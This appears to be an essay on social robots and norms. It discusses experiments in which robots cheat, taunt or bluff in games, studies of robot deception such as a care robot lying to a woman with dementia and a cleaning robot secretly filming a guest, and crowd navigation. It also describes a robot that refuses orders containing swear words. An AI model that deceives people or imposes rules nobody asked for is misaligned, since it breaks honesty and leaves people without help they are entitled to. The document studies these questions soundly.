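A robot that refuses someone's order or tries to beat them at draughts works against what that person wants at that moment. Bartneck and Forlizzi had good reason to count competing in a game as social behaviour, because opponents agree about far more than they dispute.

Suppose Mrs Hall plays draughts with her robot. Each is trying to beat the other, but they can compete only because they agree to take turns, to move diagonally and to stop when one player has no moves left.

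The philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule. *Constitutive* rules make an activity possible, often by stating what counts as what. In draughts, a piece that reaches the far row counts as a king, and no such kings existed before the game had rules. *Regulative* rules govern behaviour that could exist without them. Table manners are regulative because people ate before they had them. A rule against gloating is also regulative, because Mrs Hall could still play a valid game against a robot that gloats.

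Michael Bratman's three conditions for *shared cooperative activity* help show where cooperation between opponents ends. Each participant must respond to the other's intentions and actions, be committed to the joint activity, and be committed to helping the other do their part. Two people painting a house together can meet all three. Draughts players meet the first because each responds to the other's moves, and the second as long as both want to play a proper game. They meet the third only in part. The robot should pick up a piece that Mrs Hall has dropped, but it doesn't have to warn her about a trap, because warning her every time would make it a tutor instead of an opponent.

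On this view, a robot that sneaks a captured piece back onto the board is no longer playing draughts, while one that gloats is still playing, but rudely.

### Cheating and bad manners

In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that either played fairly, declared itself the winner of rounds it had lost, or changed its hand gesture to win. According to the summary in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), people spoke more to a robot that cheated and were more inclined to treat it as an agent, especially if it changed its gesture. Short's team concluded that cheating implied a desire to win. A robot that announces the wrong winner may have misread the player's hand, but a switch from rock to paper is hard to see as an accident. Players in both cheating groups also rated the game as less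 fair and honest.

Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether cheating is special or whether any breach of a norm has this effect. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a Nao robot run by a hidden operator. On two of the occasions when the robot lost, it did one of four things:

| Robot's behaviour after losing | Share of the player's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Changed its gesture and claimed the win | 35% |
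| Told the player "you still suck at this game" | 15% |
| Swore | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

Two rounds are about 7% of 30, so players whose robot stretched its hand talked no more than usual. The insult and the swearing mostly amused people. Cheating more often made them angry, confused or surprised, and they rated the cheating robot less fair than the others.

These reactions fit Searle's distinction, since only the cheat broke a rule that makes the game what it is. But cheating was also the only behaviour that made the player lose a round, and having a result to argue about would explain some of the extra talking. In the survey afterwards, people described the cheating robot as an agent significantly more often than the one that stretched its hand, but not significantly more often than the ones that swore or insulted them.

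A little cheating might make a robot more engaging, but it can also make people trust the robot much less. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 people watched videos of a game of Battleship. When the robot moved a ship out of the line of fire, its average score for trustworthiness fell from 5.6 to 2.4 out of 7, while its score for intelligence rose slightly, from 4.95 to 5.22. A human player who did the same thing lost about as much trust and seemed slightly less intelligent. Cheating would be a poor choice for Mrs Hall's robot, because she also has to trust its reminders about her tablets.

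### Taunting

Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, studied a robot that belittles its opponent. Forty people played 35 rounds against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each round, the player chose one of eight gates after seeing each gate's reward, the penalty for meeting a guard there and the probability of meeting one. Pepper told half the players things like "you are a great player" and the other half that they were terrible. The remarks were unrelated to how well anyone was playing, and players couldn't check them because they saw their results only at the end.

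Roth and colleagues measured how rationally people played, using the same kind of model that relates Mrs Hall's use of the stairs to her preferences. Its measure of consistency, here called *λ*, is 0 for someone who picks at random and rises as choices get better. It was 0.58 for the encouraged players and 0.51 for the discouraged ones. If one gate were worth two points more than another, the encouraged players would therefore choose it about 3.2 times as often, and the discouraged players about 2.8 times.

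That difference is small, and the two groups won about equally often. Sixteen of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, as did 15 of the 20 encouraged ones. Among participants who later played a second session, the pattern in the first session was reversed, with a *λ* of 0.39 for discouragement and 0.23 for encouragement. The evidence that taunts make people play worse is therefore weak.

The effect on people's feelings is better supported. Discouraged players were less happy afterwards and liked the activity less. Twelve of the 40 players thought the robot was trying to distract them, and four of those twelve had heard only encouragement.

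Whether taunting is acceptable depends on the regulative norms of the people playing. Old friends playing cards may expect insults and find a polite robot dull, but a stranger in a hospital waiting room probably doesn't expect to be insulted.

### Letting someone win

A robot can also cheat in the other player's favour. Yasuda and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot changed its gesture to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in the other conditions. A robot could perhaps lose on purpose without the other player realising. But the experiment measured how people perceived the robot, so it doesn't show whether a child learns more from an opponent that lets her win.

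A robot might lose to a beginner on purpose because she may give up if she always loses. But she will then misjudge her own skill, and she will think she is in a contest when her opponent isn't trying to win. An open handicap avoids most of these problems. If the robot starts with eight pieces against her twelve and tells her so, it can try its hardest, and she will have earned any win. Pepper's compliments had the same fault as a thrown game, because it told players they were brilliant however they played.

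### Bluffs and playful tricks

A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand deceives her opponents without breaking any rules. They have joined a game in which bets may mislead. *Manipulating Mental States* (2015) presents a robot built for this sort of play. It models how a person's beliefs change with what she sees, simulates how its next actions would look from her position, and chooses actions that lead her to believe what serves the robot's goal. A sales robot could use the same method on a customer, who has not agreed to be bluffed.

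Even in a game, players accept deception only from certain participants. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people bet chocolate coins on finding the ace among three shuffled cards. Two robots that looked like desk lamps took part. The "Dealer" competed openly against the player, and the "Advisor" recommended a card. For half the players, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, after which the two robots turned to each other and celebrated.

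Sixteen of the 24 players who got the bad advice said in interviews that the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two called the advice a mistake. "I trusted him. I listened to him," one complained. These players also had more negative attitudes to robots in general than the other group did, at least straight after the game.

The two groups differed in outcome as well as deception, because one had just lost everything and the other had won every round. A group that lost despite honest advice would have shown how much of the bitterness came from losing. Still, the players who talked of betrayal were complaining about the robot that was supposed to be on their side, whereas everyone knew that the Dealer was playing against them.

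Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, tested a gentler trick outside any game. Turkish ice-cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away, but always hand it over in the end. A robot arm did the same with a plastic-looking cone on a 55-centimetre rod, bouncing it sideways, twisting it out of reach and swinging it in a wide arc. All 91 participants also had a plain handover, with the order randomised, and nobody warned them about the tricks.

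People found the teasing version more enjoyable and engaging, and they rated the robot as more competent. They also trusted it less, felt less safe and felt less capable themselves, even though the trick was brief and harmless. The loss of trust hardly matters at an ice-cream stall, but a robot that hands people their walking sticks should not tease them this way.

### Lying, hiding and pretending

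Outside play, people usually haven't agreed to be misled. The philosopher John Danaher classifies robot deception by its subject, and *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes his definitions. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the world. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals an ability or internal state that it has, and in *superficial state deception*, it suggests that it has one it lacks.

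Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one story about one of these kinds:

| Kind of deception | Story | Called it deceptive | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Offered a common justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the world | A care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | 55% | +23 | 58% |
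| Hiding an ability | A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films the guest | 73% | −75 | 24% |
| Feigning a state | A robot in a shop complains of soreness while carrying a couch | 55% | −39 | 27% |

People defended the lie to Maria mainly as a way of preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Some defended the filming as protection against burglars or a check on the cleaning, but 58 of the 161 people who read that story thought that nothing could justify it. Most of the 161 also blamed somebody else, and 111 named the owner or manager of the house.

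People who defended the robot's feigned soreness usually said that it wanted to bond with its colleagues. In the story, however, a worker takes pity on the robot and gets another employee to carry the couch. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people may have disapproved because the robot's pretence left someone else to do its work.

The study's main weakness is that each kind of deception appeared in only one story. The lie helped the person who heard it, while the camera helped the owner to the guest's detriment, so people may have been judging whom the deception benefited more than what kind it was. They might well condemn a robot that lied to Maria to get her to sign something, and forgive one that feigned cheerfulness to comfort her.

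Feigned states are also hard to avoid. The empathic refusals that people liked in Kuzmenko and Shvai's study expressed concern that the robot presumably didn't feel. According to Rosero and colleagues, critics argue that such displays leave people open to manipulation and may gradually weaken their ability to respond to real social cues. Defenders reply that the displays don't deceive anyone if they are consistent, suit the situation and come from a robot whose design gives people accurate expectations of its abilities.

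One difficulty for the defenders is what *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls *partial deception*. People can know that a robot is a machine and still feel sorry for it or hesitate to hurt it. Anita might have put the couch down even if the robot had worn a label stating that it felt nothing. Accurate information therefore helps but doesn't fully protect people. A yes-or-no test for deception may also be too crude. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) instead divides deception by human-like machines into levels.

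### Should a care robot lie to Maria?

The case for the lie is that the truth would hurt Maria and do her no good. She would learn of her husband's death as if for the first time, forget it and ask again, so a strictly honest robot might put her through fresh grief several times a day. Human carers face the same question, and many people would consider a white lie kinder. On this view, the norm of protecting her outweighs the norm of honesty.

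The approval scores support this only weakly. The average of +23 is well short of strong approval, and the answers varied so widely that many people must have disapproved. The scores also measure what onlookers think, not what Maria would want.

There are several arguments against telling Maria that her husband will be home soon. The lie may not work, because she may wait at the window for him. On a clear morning she may realise that the robot has been deceiving her, and then she has reason to doubt what it says about her medicine too. The robot also has to be right about her condition, because the same lie would be cruel to a recently widowed woman who was merely confused by a fever.

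Maria's family may also be misled if nobody has told them that the robot does this. Unlike a nurse, a programmer who decides on the lie in advance can't see Maria's face and change course.

The story makes lying look more necessary than it is. It rules out ignoring Maria and calling her doctor each time, but the robot could also say, "You're thinking about Steven. What was he like when you met?" A robot should try this answer first because it is kind and contains nothing false, although it steers her away from her question, which some people would also count as deception.

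If it doesn't calm her, the lie is easiest to defend when Maria agreed to it earlier, while she could still understand the choice. Mrs Hall could settle this in her personal rules, along with what should happen after a fall. Without such an agreement, the people who know Maria should decide, and they should be able to see what the robot has told her.

### Conditions for playing against people

For games and tricks, four conditions seem reasonable, though experiments support them very unevenly.

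The best-supported condition is that players know the rules. Players reacted worse to a robot that changed its gesture than to one that swore at them, and the false Advisor caused outrage in a game where everyone knew the Dealer was an opponent. The rules should therefore cover which side each robot is on.

The case for consent rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Consent explains why a bluff is fair in poker and unfair in a shop, but the ice-cream experiment didn't compare people who had agreed to the tricks with people who hadn't. A warning might have preserved people's trust, or it might have spoiled the joke. A robot also can't rely on consent from a bystander, such as a person it refuses to let past in a corridor.

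No experiment described here varied the stakes. Low stakes limit the damage a robot can do, and people plausibly forgive more when less depends on the result. But players still felt betrayed when only a handful of chocolate coins was at stake.

The freedom to leave is also supported only by argument, and it matters most for people who depend on the robot. A customer who tires of the ice-cream trick can walk away. But if Mrs Hall needs the robot she plays draughts with to bring her supper, she may keep playing for fear of offending it, so the robot should tell her that it will bring supper whether or not she plays.

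## How should a robot move among people who may not give way?

When a person and a robot meet in a corridor, one of them may have to give way, even though the person never agreed to compete. Walking is a good case for studying cooperation because researchers have measures for it that they lack for something like a butler's discretion. They can record how close the robot came to people, how many seconds each side lost and who went first.

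### Personal space and passing

In 1966, the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, based on how comfortable people feel with someone at that distance. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) lists them as the intimate zone, up to 0.45 metres; the personal zone, up to 1.2 metres; the social zone, up to 3.6 metres; and the public zone beyond that. Experiments with robots show that the size of the zones changes with the robot's height, appearance, speed, voice and what it is doing.

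A robot can't treat these distances as fixed limits. In a corridor two metres wide, a person and a robot that are each half a metre wide can pass at most one metre apart, even if both brush the walls. A robot that always kept 1.2 metres away could never pass anyone there. Most people accept a stranger coming close for a second in a narrow corridor, but would object if the stranger stood that close in an empty lobby.

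Passing also requires a convention. Two people walking towards each other pass easily if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If one steps right and the other left, they block each other, which would happen half the time if each chose a side at random. A robot can usually avoid blocking people this way by learning which side they use locally.

### Why careful robots freeze

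In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

Growing uncertainty can cause this. Suppose a robot knows a woman's position to within 10 centimetres, but the possible error grows by 30 centimetres on each side for every second it predicts ahead. She is half a metre wide and walking down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Three seconds from now, some part of her could be at any point across the corridor, so the robot finds no safe way past.

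Trautman explains in a doctoral thesis that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is heading, so the better predictions many researchers tried to make are not enough to solve the problem. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, and the robot has to go around them even if they would let it through. In one test, a robot that didn't expect people to make room took such a wide detour that it hit a wall.

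People get through crowds by adjusting to one another. Trautman and Krause's method therefore predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate prediction for each walker, which gives a probability for every path they might take. It then considers combinations of paths and multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

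1 − *α*e^(−*d*/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two walkers, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much closeness counts against a combination. If *α* is 0.99 and 2*h*² is half a metre, the factor is 0.34 at a distance of 20 centimetres and 0.98 at two metres. Over four moments, a pair of paths that stays 20 centimetres apart keeps about 1% of its weight, while a pair that stays two metres apart keeps 93%. The most probable combinations are therefore ones where everyone moves aside a little, and the robot follows the path that the best combination gives it.

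### Three months in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in 488 runs through a university cafeteria. The robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. People hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

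An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe:

| How the robot chose its path | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicted everyone jointly | 89 | 28% |
| Predicted everyone jointly and used their likely destinations | 108 | 19% |
| A person steered it | 85 | 0% |

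The first planner also used people's likely destinations, so expecting people to make room evidently mattered more than knowing where they were going. A fifth method, which drove straight ahead and slowed for obstacles, was always safe but made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

The table exaggerates the benefit of joint prediction, because the first planner happened to face denser crowds. The counts that Trautman and colleagues give for each density imply that the best planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the first. On that estimate, expecting cooperation halved the number of unsafe runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners that relied on prediction failed consistently.

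### What newer tests measure

Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, compared three older planners with six that learned from simulated practice or demonstrations. The simulations included a doorway, a corridor, an intersection and open spaces. The learned planners generally reached their goals more often and more safely, although the two kinds did about equally well in the corridor. The most successful planner overall predicted people's movements before choosing its own.

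Each kind of planner had an advantage, since the learned ones had practised in the same simulator and the older ones received a map and everyone's exact position. The simulated people also followed fixed rules of movement, so they couldn't learn to exploit a robot's weaknesses. Alyassi and colleagues acknowledge that simulators don't capture the varied ways people respond to robots. They also criticise several recent methods for predicting people's movements without modelling how the robot affects them. Trautman and Krause identified much the same flaw in 2010.

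The results also depend on what researchers measure. Alyassi and colleagues list 26 measures, including collisions with people, time spent in their personal space and failure to progress towards the goal. A robot that freezes in an empty corner scores perfectly on the first two but makes no progress. According to *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025), researchers have not agreed on a standard test, so they may reach contradictory conclusions.

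A planner might do better if it could interpret what people are doing. Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested whether multimodal models can do this, using 60 scenes that robots had filmed on a university campus. Each scene lasted 2.5 seconds and contained six or seven people on average. The models answered 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they moved and whether they were, for example, avoiding the robot. At least five people answered questions about each scene, and a model's score was the average share of them who gave the same answer as the model:

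| Source of the answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 74% |
| Hand-written rules | 64% |
| o4-mini, the best model | 62% |
| Average person | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 50% |

Munje and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse than the simple rules, which used data on people's positions. But the best model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Even the most common human answer scored only 74%, because people often interpreted the same scene differently. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A model that describes a scene correctly may still be too slow to steer a robot.

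### When the other person keeps going

In the cafeteria, one customer noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path when something blocked it, and kept moving round to stay in front of it. The researchers called this the "robot dance". It was harmless fun, but joint prediction assumes that people want to avoid a collision and will do their share, so it doesn't help when someone understands the robot and prefers to stand in its way.

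Pedestrians have a practical reason not to give way to a driverless car. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes how residents of Rome cross a busy street calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash, because the residents know how local drivers behave. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, they can step out in front of it every time. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, an analysis of videos and a modelling study as evidence that pedestrians may exploit driverless cars once they understand them.

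Game theorists call this kind of contest *chicken*, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian reach a crossing point together. Waiting costs either of them 1, going first costs nothing and a collision costs each of them 20. The table gives the robot's cost first:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
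| Robot waits | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Robot goes | 0, 1 | 20, 20 |

If the pedestrian goes with probability *q*, the robot's average penalty for going is 20*q*, while its penalty for waiting is always 1. These penalties are equal when *q* is 0.05. The same calculation applies to the pedestrian, so if each goes with probability 0.05, they are in equilibrium and neither can do better by changing. Both then go in 0.05 × 0.05 of encounters, or one in 400. A robot with 100 such encounters a day would hit somebody about every four days, which is unacceptable.

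In this simple version, the robot saves no time by taking the risk, since its average loss is 1, the same as if it always waited. In about 90% of encounters, both sides wait and neither benefits.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) made the game more realistic by spreading the decision over many turns. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian each move one or two squares towards the crossing point. The program works backwards from that point, using the value of each possible next position to find the best choice in the present one. As the two get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down. When only one slows, the other goes first. This resolves most encounters early, but if position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies still leave some chance of a collision.

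*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first demonstration of this strategy on a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to slow down by putting a foot on every floor tile. The experiment required hiding pedestrians from the vehicle's normal obstacle detection, so a passenger held down a switch that would stop the vehicle at once if released.

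Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of the conflicts. As the model predicts, they became more likely to yield as they approached the crossing point. But the model fitted their behaviour best when a collision was set to be only as bad as losing three seconds, so they evidently didn't fear injury. They may have trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle, or been avoiding the mild discomfort of a near miss. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger's reactions.

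The experiment shows that the model can describe how people behave around a very slow vehicle. It doesn't show how much time the strategy saves, because it had no comparison in which people crossed in front of a vehicle that always yielded.

### Asking, taking turns and pushing forward

A robot can often avoid a contest over who gives way by communicating. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that could clear its path by moving, speaking, drawing in its arm or touching people. The system got the robot moving again and improved people's opinion of it. Even a small movement can help, since people may not know whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off. A spoken request also lets someone who hasn't noticed the robot step aside, which game theory alone can't do.

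A convention helps when both sides have noticed each other. If the robot and the pedestrian in the example took turns going first, each would lose an average of 0.5 instead of 1, and they would never collide. "Whoever arrives first goes first" would work about as well if both could tell who that was. But a pedestrian who knows that the robot will always stop can still gain by ignoring the convention. Among people, other people's disapproval discourages this. It is less certain whether bystanders would object to someone pushing in front of a robot.

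Camara and Fox suggest replacing the threat of a collision with smaller penalties that the vehicle can impose more often. They mention proposals to sound a horn or spray water at people who deliberately block the vehicle, but their own research explores having it enter a person's personal space. They recognise that this conflicts with engineers' normal duty not to harm the public, and they consider the legal status of even small penalties unclear. In the version of their model with unequal players, the player with more to lose from a collision yields more often, so the approach would also reward companies for building heavier vehicles.

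Their idea of a *trust zone* provides another objection. This is the range of distances at which a person can no longer get out of the way but the vehicle can still stop. Suppose a delivery robot is 60 centimetres wide, moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs half a metre to stop. Someone who steps aside at 1.4 metres per second can clear its path if it is at least 64 centimetres away, so her trust zone is only 14 centimetres long. Someone on crutches who moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second needs two seconds, in which the robot travels three metres, so his trust zone is 2.5 metres long. A robot that moved close to people to make them yield would therefore most frighten those least able to get out of its way.

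It seems acceptable for a robot to edge forward to show where it is heading, as long as it starts far enough away for people to move and stops if they don't. If somebody still blocks it, the robot should ask them to move, try another route or call staff. It is usually better for a delivery to arrive five minutes late than for the robot to threaten anyone. If a hospital robot is carrying something urgent, a nurse can clear the corridor far more effectively than the robot could by pretending it might hit someone.

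### When a robot that yields gets in the way

A robot can also obstruct people while it is trying to give way. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, met a delivery robot while riding his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood. According to ABC7's *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025), Chaney said it kept blocking him. When he got past, it cut him off and stopped. His scooter hit the back of the robot, which then reversed into him.

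Serve Robotics, which owns the robot, gave a different account. Its statement, quoted in Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), said that the robot had tried to let Chaney go first and had then stopped completely. Chaney's video had more than 26 million views in less than two weeks, according to The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025). It brought hateful attacks on him as well as criticism of the company.

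Both accounts could be largely true. A robot that swerves to make room may choose the same side as the scooter, just as two walkers sometimes step into each other's path. If the robot then stops because the scooter is too close, it stops directly in front of the scooter. The game of chicken leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a waiting robot is no longer in the way. On a narrow pavement, a stationary robot can be as much of an obstacle as a moving one, particularly for someone who can't step off the kerb to get around it.

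A robot on a pavement should move to one side early, leave enough width for a wheelchair or scooter, and never wait on a dropped kerb. Tests should check whether it does these things, but none of the 26 measures listed by Alyassi and colleagues directly records how long the robot delayed a person.

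## Should robots follow human norms at all?

The delivery robot that stopped in front of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter may have been trying to let him go first. Better engineering could probably prevent such mistakes. A more basic worry is that a robot might follow a community's norms perfectly and still do harm, because the norms are bad or because people developed them for one another and not for machines.

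### The case for well-mannered robots

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) reviewed 69 studies published from 2006 to early 2023 and concluded that people usually find robots that follow norms more acceptable, trustworthy and effective. For example, robots that kept a steady pace and a straight path seemed safer, and people complied more often with polite robots.

Following norms also makes robots easier to predict. If everyone in a hospital passes on the left, a robot that does the same won't surprise anybody, even if passing on the right would work just as well. This argument applies to any shared norm, whether or not the norm is a good one.

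Lawrence also ran an experiment in which people competed in a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. For one group, the robot stole the participant's object, damaged boxes marked "fragile", made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory and used up part of the participant's turn. This group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than those whose robot behaved well. Two of the four offences also put the participant at a disadvantage in the game, which may explain some of these reactions.

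The evidence in the review is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Some participants only watched a video of a robot, looked at a picture of one or met one in a simulation. Lawrence calls for more direct encounters, longer studies and measures other than questionnaires. People who like a polite robot in a short clip may find its politeness tedious after a few weeks. Researchers have also concentrated on a few kinds of norm. The review includes 14 studies of robots that broke norms of communication and 11 of robots that broke norms of navigation, but only six on general social conduct, such as littering or cutting in line.

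The results don't all favour imitating humans either. In two studies, following norms did not always make a robot seem more socially intelligent. Another study suggested that people find a robot less intrusive if it waits for the lift at a fixed spot outside the queue, which would be odd for a person to do.

Breaking a norm can even help. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (Winkle et al., 2021), a female-presenting robot answered back to sexist abuse, although people tend to expect women and digital assistants to stay agreeable. This raised the robot's credibility among girls and reduced gender bias among boys. Abuse also violates a norm, so the robot broke one norm to uphold another, and the result doesn't support rudeness in general.

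### Do people want the same norms for robots?

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found early evidence that people judge robots by a different standard from humans. They asked 316 people online about a train without brakes that will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot switches it to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. People had a stronger expectation that the robot should switch the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. This suggests that a robot that followed the norm for humans would disappoint people.

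Later experiments have partly confirmed the result. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings of the robot, and Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared the United States with Japan. Participants used a slider to show how much blame the man or the robot deserved. In some versions, the choice was whether to open a chute that would stop the train and kill one miner. The average ratings were:

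| Experiment | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, switch, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, Japan and United States | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

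In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for holding back. The first two rows are the only ones where they blamed the robot much less than the human for acting.

The effect is small and doesn't always appear. Malle and Scheutz failed to find it in another experiment with 941 people, and in their first experiment it vanished when the wording drew attention to the single miner. Scheutz and Malle also studied a version in which the agent deliberately uses one person as a means of saving four. According to Komatsu and colleagues, Malle and Scheutz reported an average effect of a quarter of a standard deviation across studies of more than 3,000 Americans. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such difference. Participants blamed agents that broke norms more than agents that kept them, whether the agent was a human or a machine.

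Appearance may matter too. When the drawing showed a humanoid robot, people's pattern of blame resembled the one for the man. But in Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, the difference between the humanoid and the mechanical robot was too small to rule out chance.

People can blame a robot more than a human while holding both to the same norm. Before revealing what the agent did, Komatsu and colleagues asked whether it was permissible to open the chute. Among Americans, 54.8% said it was permissible for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Among Japanese participants, the figures were 50.6% and 39.7%, so only the Japanese answers suggest a separate norm for robots. People may blame the robot more because they find it easier to imagine why a human would hesitate to kill someone than why a robot would.

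These figures leave out everyone who refused to treat the robot as a moral agent, for instance because it has no moral compass or because its programmers deserve the blame. About a quarter of the Americans who read about a robot refused, compared with 19% of the Japanese participants. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context can make people more likely to see a machine as a moral agent.

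Young children may distinguish conventions from morals when they judge robots. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, five- and six-year-olds rated stories about humans and robots similarly when the stories involved ordinary conventions. In the moral stories, they considered it more appropriate to save a human who had behaved immorally than a robot that had behaved immorally.

The results bear on how researchers collect everyday norms, even though few social robots will ever control a train. Malle, Rosen and colleagues collected norms for libraries and restaurants by asking participants what people should do there. Asking what a *robot* should do would be safer, because a robot that applied norms for people literally might take a seat in a crowded waiting room.

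### Whose norms does the robot enforce?

A norm that people want robots to follow may still be bad. In 2023, two philosophers described seven troubles with norm-compliant robots, drawing on research into how norms go wrong among humans. They objected that many roboticists seem to assume that norms represent good behaviour. Under the definition by Malle, Bello and Scheutz, even an unjust rule is a norm if enough people follow it and demand that others follow it.

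People often don't notice their own norms because everyone they know shares them, and the philosophers call the result *norm bias*. In their example, a company in western Europe asks people who know the service industry how a receptionist robot should behave. Most of them are Christian or irreligious Europeans who expect visitors to uncover their faces indoors, so the robot politely asks everyone to do this. It thereby shows disrespect to Muslim women who cover their faces for religious reasons. (The philosophers mention the hijab, which normally leaves the face visible, but the example works for the niqab.)

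*Paternalism* means overriding people's choices for their own good. Designers pick norms they consider beneficial, and a robot can impose those norms on users who never agreed to them. For example, a robot that ignores any order containing a swear word forces its users to avoid swearing when they give orders, even though their swearing harms nobody. This could be dangerous if a man falls and swears at his robot to fetch help, because the robot would leave him on the floor.

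Users could vote on the norms instead, but this risks a *tyranny of the majority*. If 51 of 100 users choose a norm, the other 49 will think the robot behaves wrongly. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem, because large majorities have supported terrible norms. For example, white Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history.

Often nobody needs to vote. For example, a robot can shake hands with people who like handshakes and wave to the rest. A vote may be unavoidable when one decision affects everybody, such as whether the robot plays music in a shared lounge.

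Several of these harms arise because the robot enforces a norm on other people instead of just following it. A receptionist robot doesn't have to comment on what visitors wear, and a robot can avoid swearing without objecting when other people swear. A sensible default would be to follow polite norms without pressing them on anyone, and to intervene only when a violation would harm somebody else.

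### Norms that people follow without wanting them

Many members of a group may privately dislike a norm while believing that the others support it. Social scientists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among American students. Many of the students disliked heavy drinking but thought they were unusual, and joined in to avoid losing their friends. In the 1970s, Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation.

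A survey can miss this. In a hypothetical care home with 100 staff, 30 want visitors to leave at eight. The other 70 would rather let them stay, but 56 of these think they are alone and tell the researchers they support the rule. The survey then shows 86% in favour. If a robot starts showing visitors out at eight, the staff have one more reason to think everyone approves, and objecting becomes harder.

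People may also agree that a norm is wrong but keep following it out of habit. The sociologist Allan Johnson called such habits *paths of least resistance*. In the philosophers' example, a company's staff believe in treating men and women equally but still listen less carefully to female managers. When asked to design robots, they recommend a masculine voice for robots that give instructions and a feminine voice for robots that help people.

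Research on what users like could lead a company to the same choice. In one study in Lawrence's review, when robots refused commands, people preferred a robot that presented as male or matched their own gender. A manufacturer that wanted users to accept its robots' refusals might choose male voices and reinforce the stereotype. If it chose a female voice, some staff who sincerely support equality might find the robot annoying without realising why. User acceptance is therefore a poor test of whether a robot should follow a norm.

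### Norms that change

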